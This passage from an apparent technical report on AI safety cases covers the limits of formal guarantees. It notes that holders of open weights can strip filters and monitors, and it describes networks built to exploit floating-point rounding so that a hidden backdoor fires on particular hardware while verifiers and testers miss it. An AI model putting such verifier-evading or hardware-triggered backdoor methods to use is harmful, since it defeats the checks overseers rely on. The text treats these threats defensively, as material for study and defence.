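*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) counts publishing a model's weights and offering access through an interface as different types of deployment. The difference matters for every guarantee that depends on a filter because, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, someone with the weights can remove the filters around a model.

A guarantee about a filter's output therefore does not restrain such a person, and neither does a domain-relative guarantee enforced by a monitor. A bound based on ordinary use is also less informative, because the developer cannot observe how people use their copies. An attacker can make unlimited attempts, and no company can detect them or stop them by closing an account.

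Releasing a model's weights also lets people feed vectors straight into its layers, as Jiang and Haghtalab did with GPT-2. A guarantee over all typed prompts would not cover these inputs.

Guarantees about the weights are still useful. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest publishing a certified rate of risky prompts with each open model, along with the rule and the distribution of prompts behind it. A company that wanted to use the model could then repeat the calculation for its own prompts. Further training changes the weights, so the certificate would no longer apply to the retrained model. A developer therefore needs separate evidence about what attackers could achieve by retraining.

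The developer also cannot withdraw downloaded copies if a defeater appears later. Updating the safety case would not change those copies, so the evidence has to be strong enough before release.

### The proved model and the running one

Even when the developer controls the deployment, the network in a proof may differ from the one that runs on the computer. Most verifiers analyse a network as a mathematical function with exact numbers, while real computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier that is sound for the mathematical function can be unsound for the running network.

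The order of operations can change the result. In exact arithmetic,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 1.

A computer using the common double-precision format can return 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, because it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it returns 1. Hardware that performs many operations at once may order them differently each time, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

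Differences this small would often be harmless, but an attacker can build a network that behaves well in the exact calculation and uses these differences to change its answers when the computer uses a particular order of operations or precision. Szász and colleagues built such networks, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Searching the whole input domain of the mathematical function would not find the trigger, because it lies in how the computer does the arithmetic.

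A proof computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network unless that network also uses exact arithmetic. A proof could instead cover every order of operations that the hardware might use, but Szász and colleagues argue that this requires much more computation. Another possible solution they mention is fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known limits.

A deployed language model can also differ in its settings from the one covered by the proof. The bounds from Wadhwa and colleagues apply to one standard way of sampling tokens and to replies up to a fixed length. They do not cover a system whose operator changes the sampling method or allows longer replies.

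Testing the deployed system avoids some of these problems, because its replies reflect the real rounding and settings. But a backdoor triggered by particular hardware could stay inactive on the testers' computers and activate on the customers'. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that both sets of computers run the network the same way.
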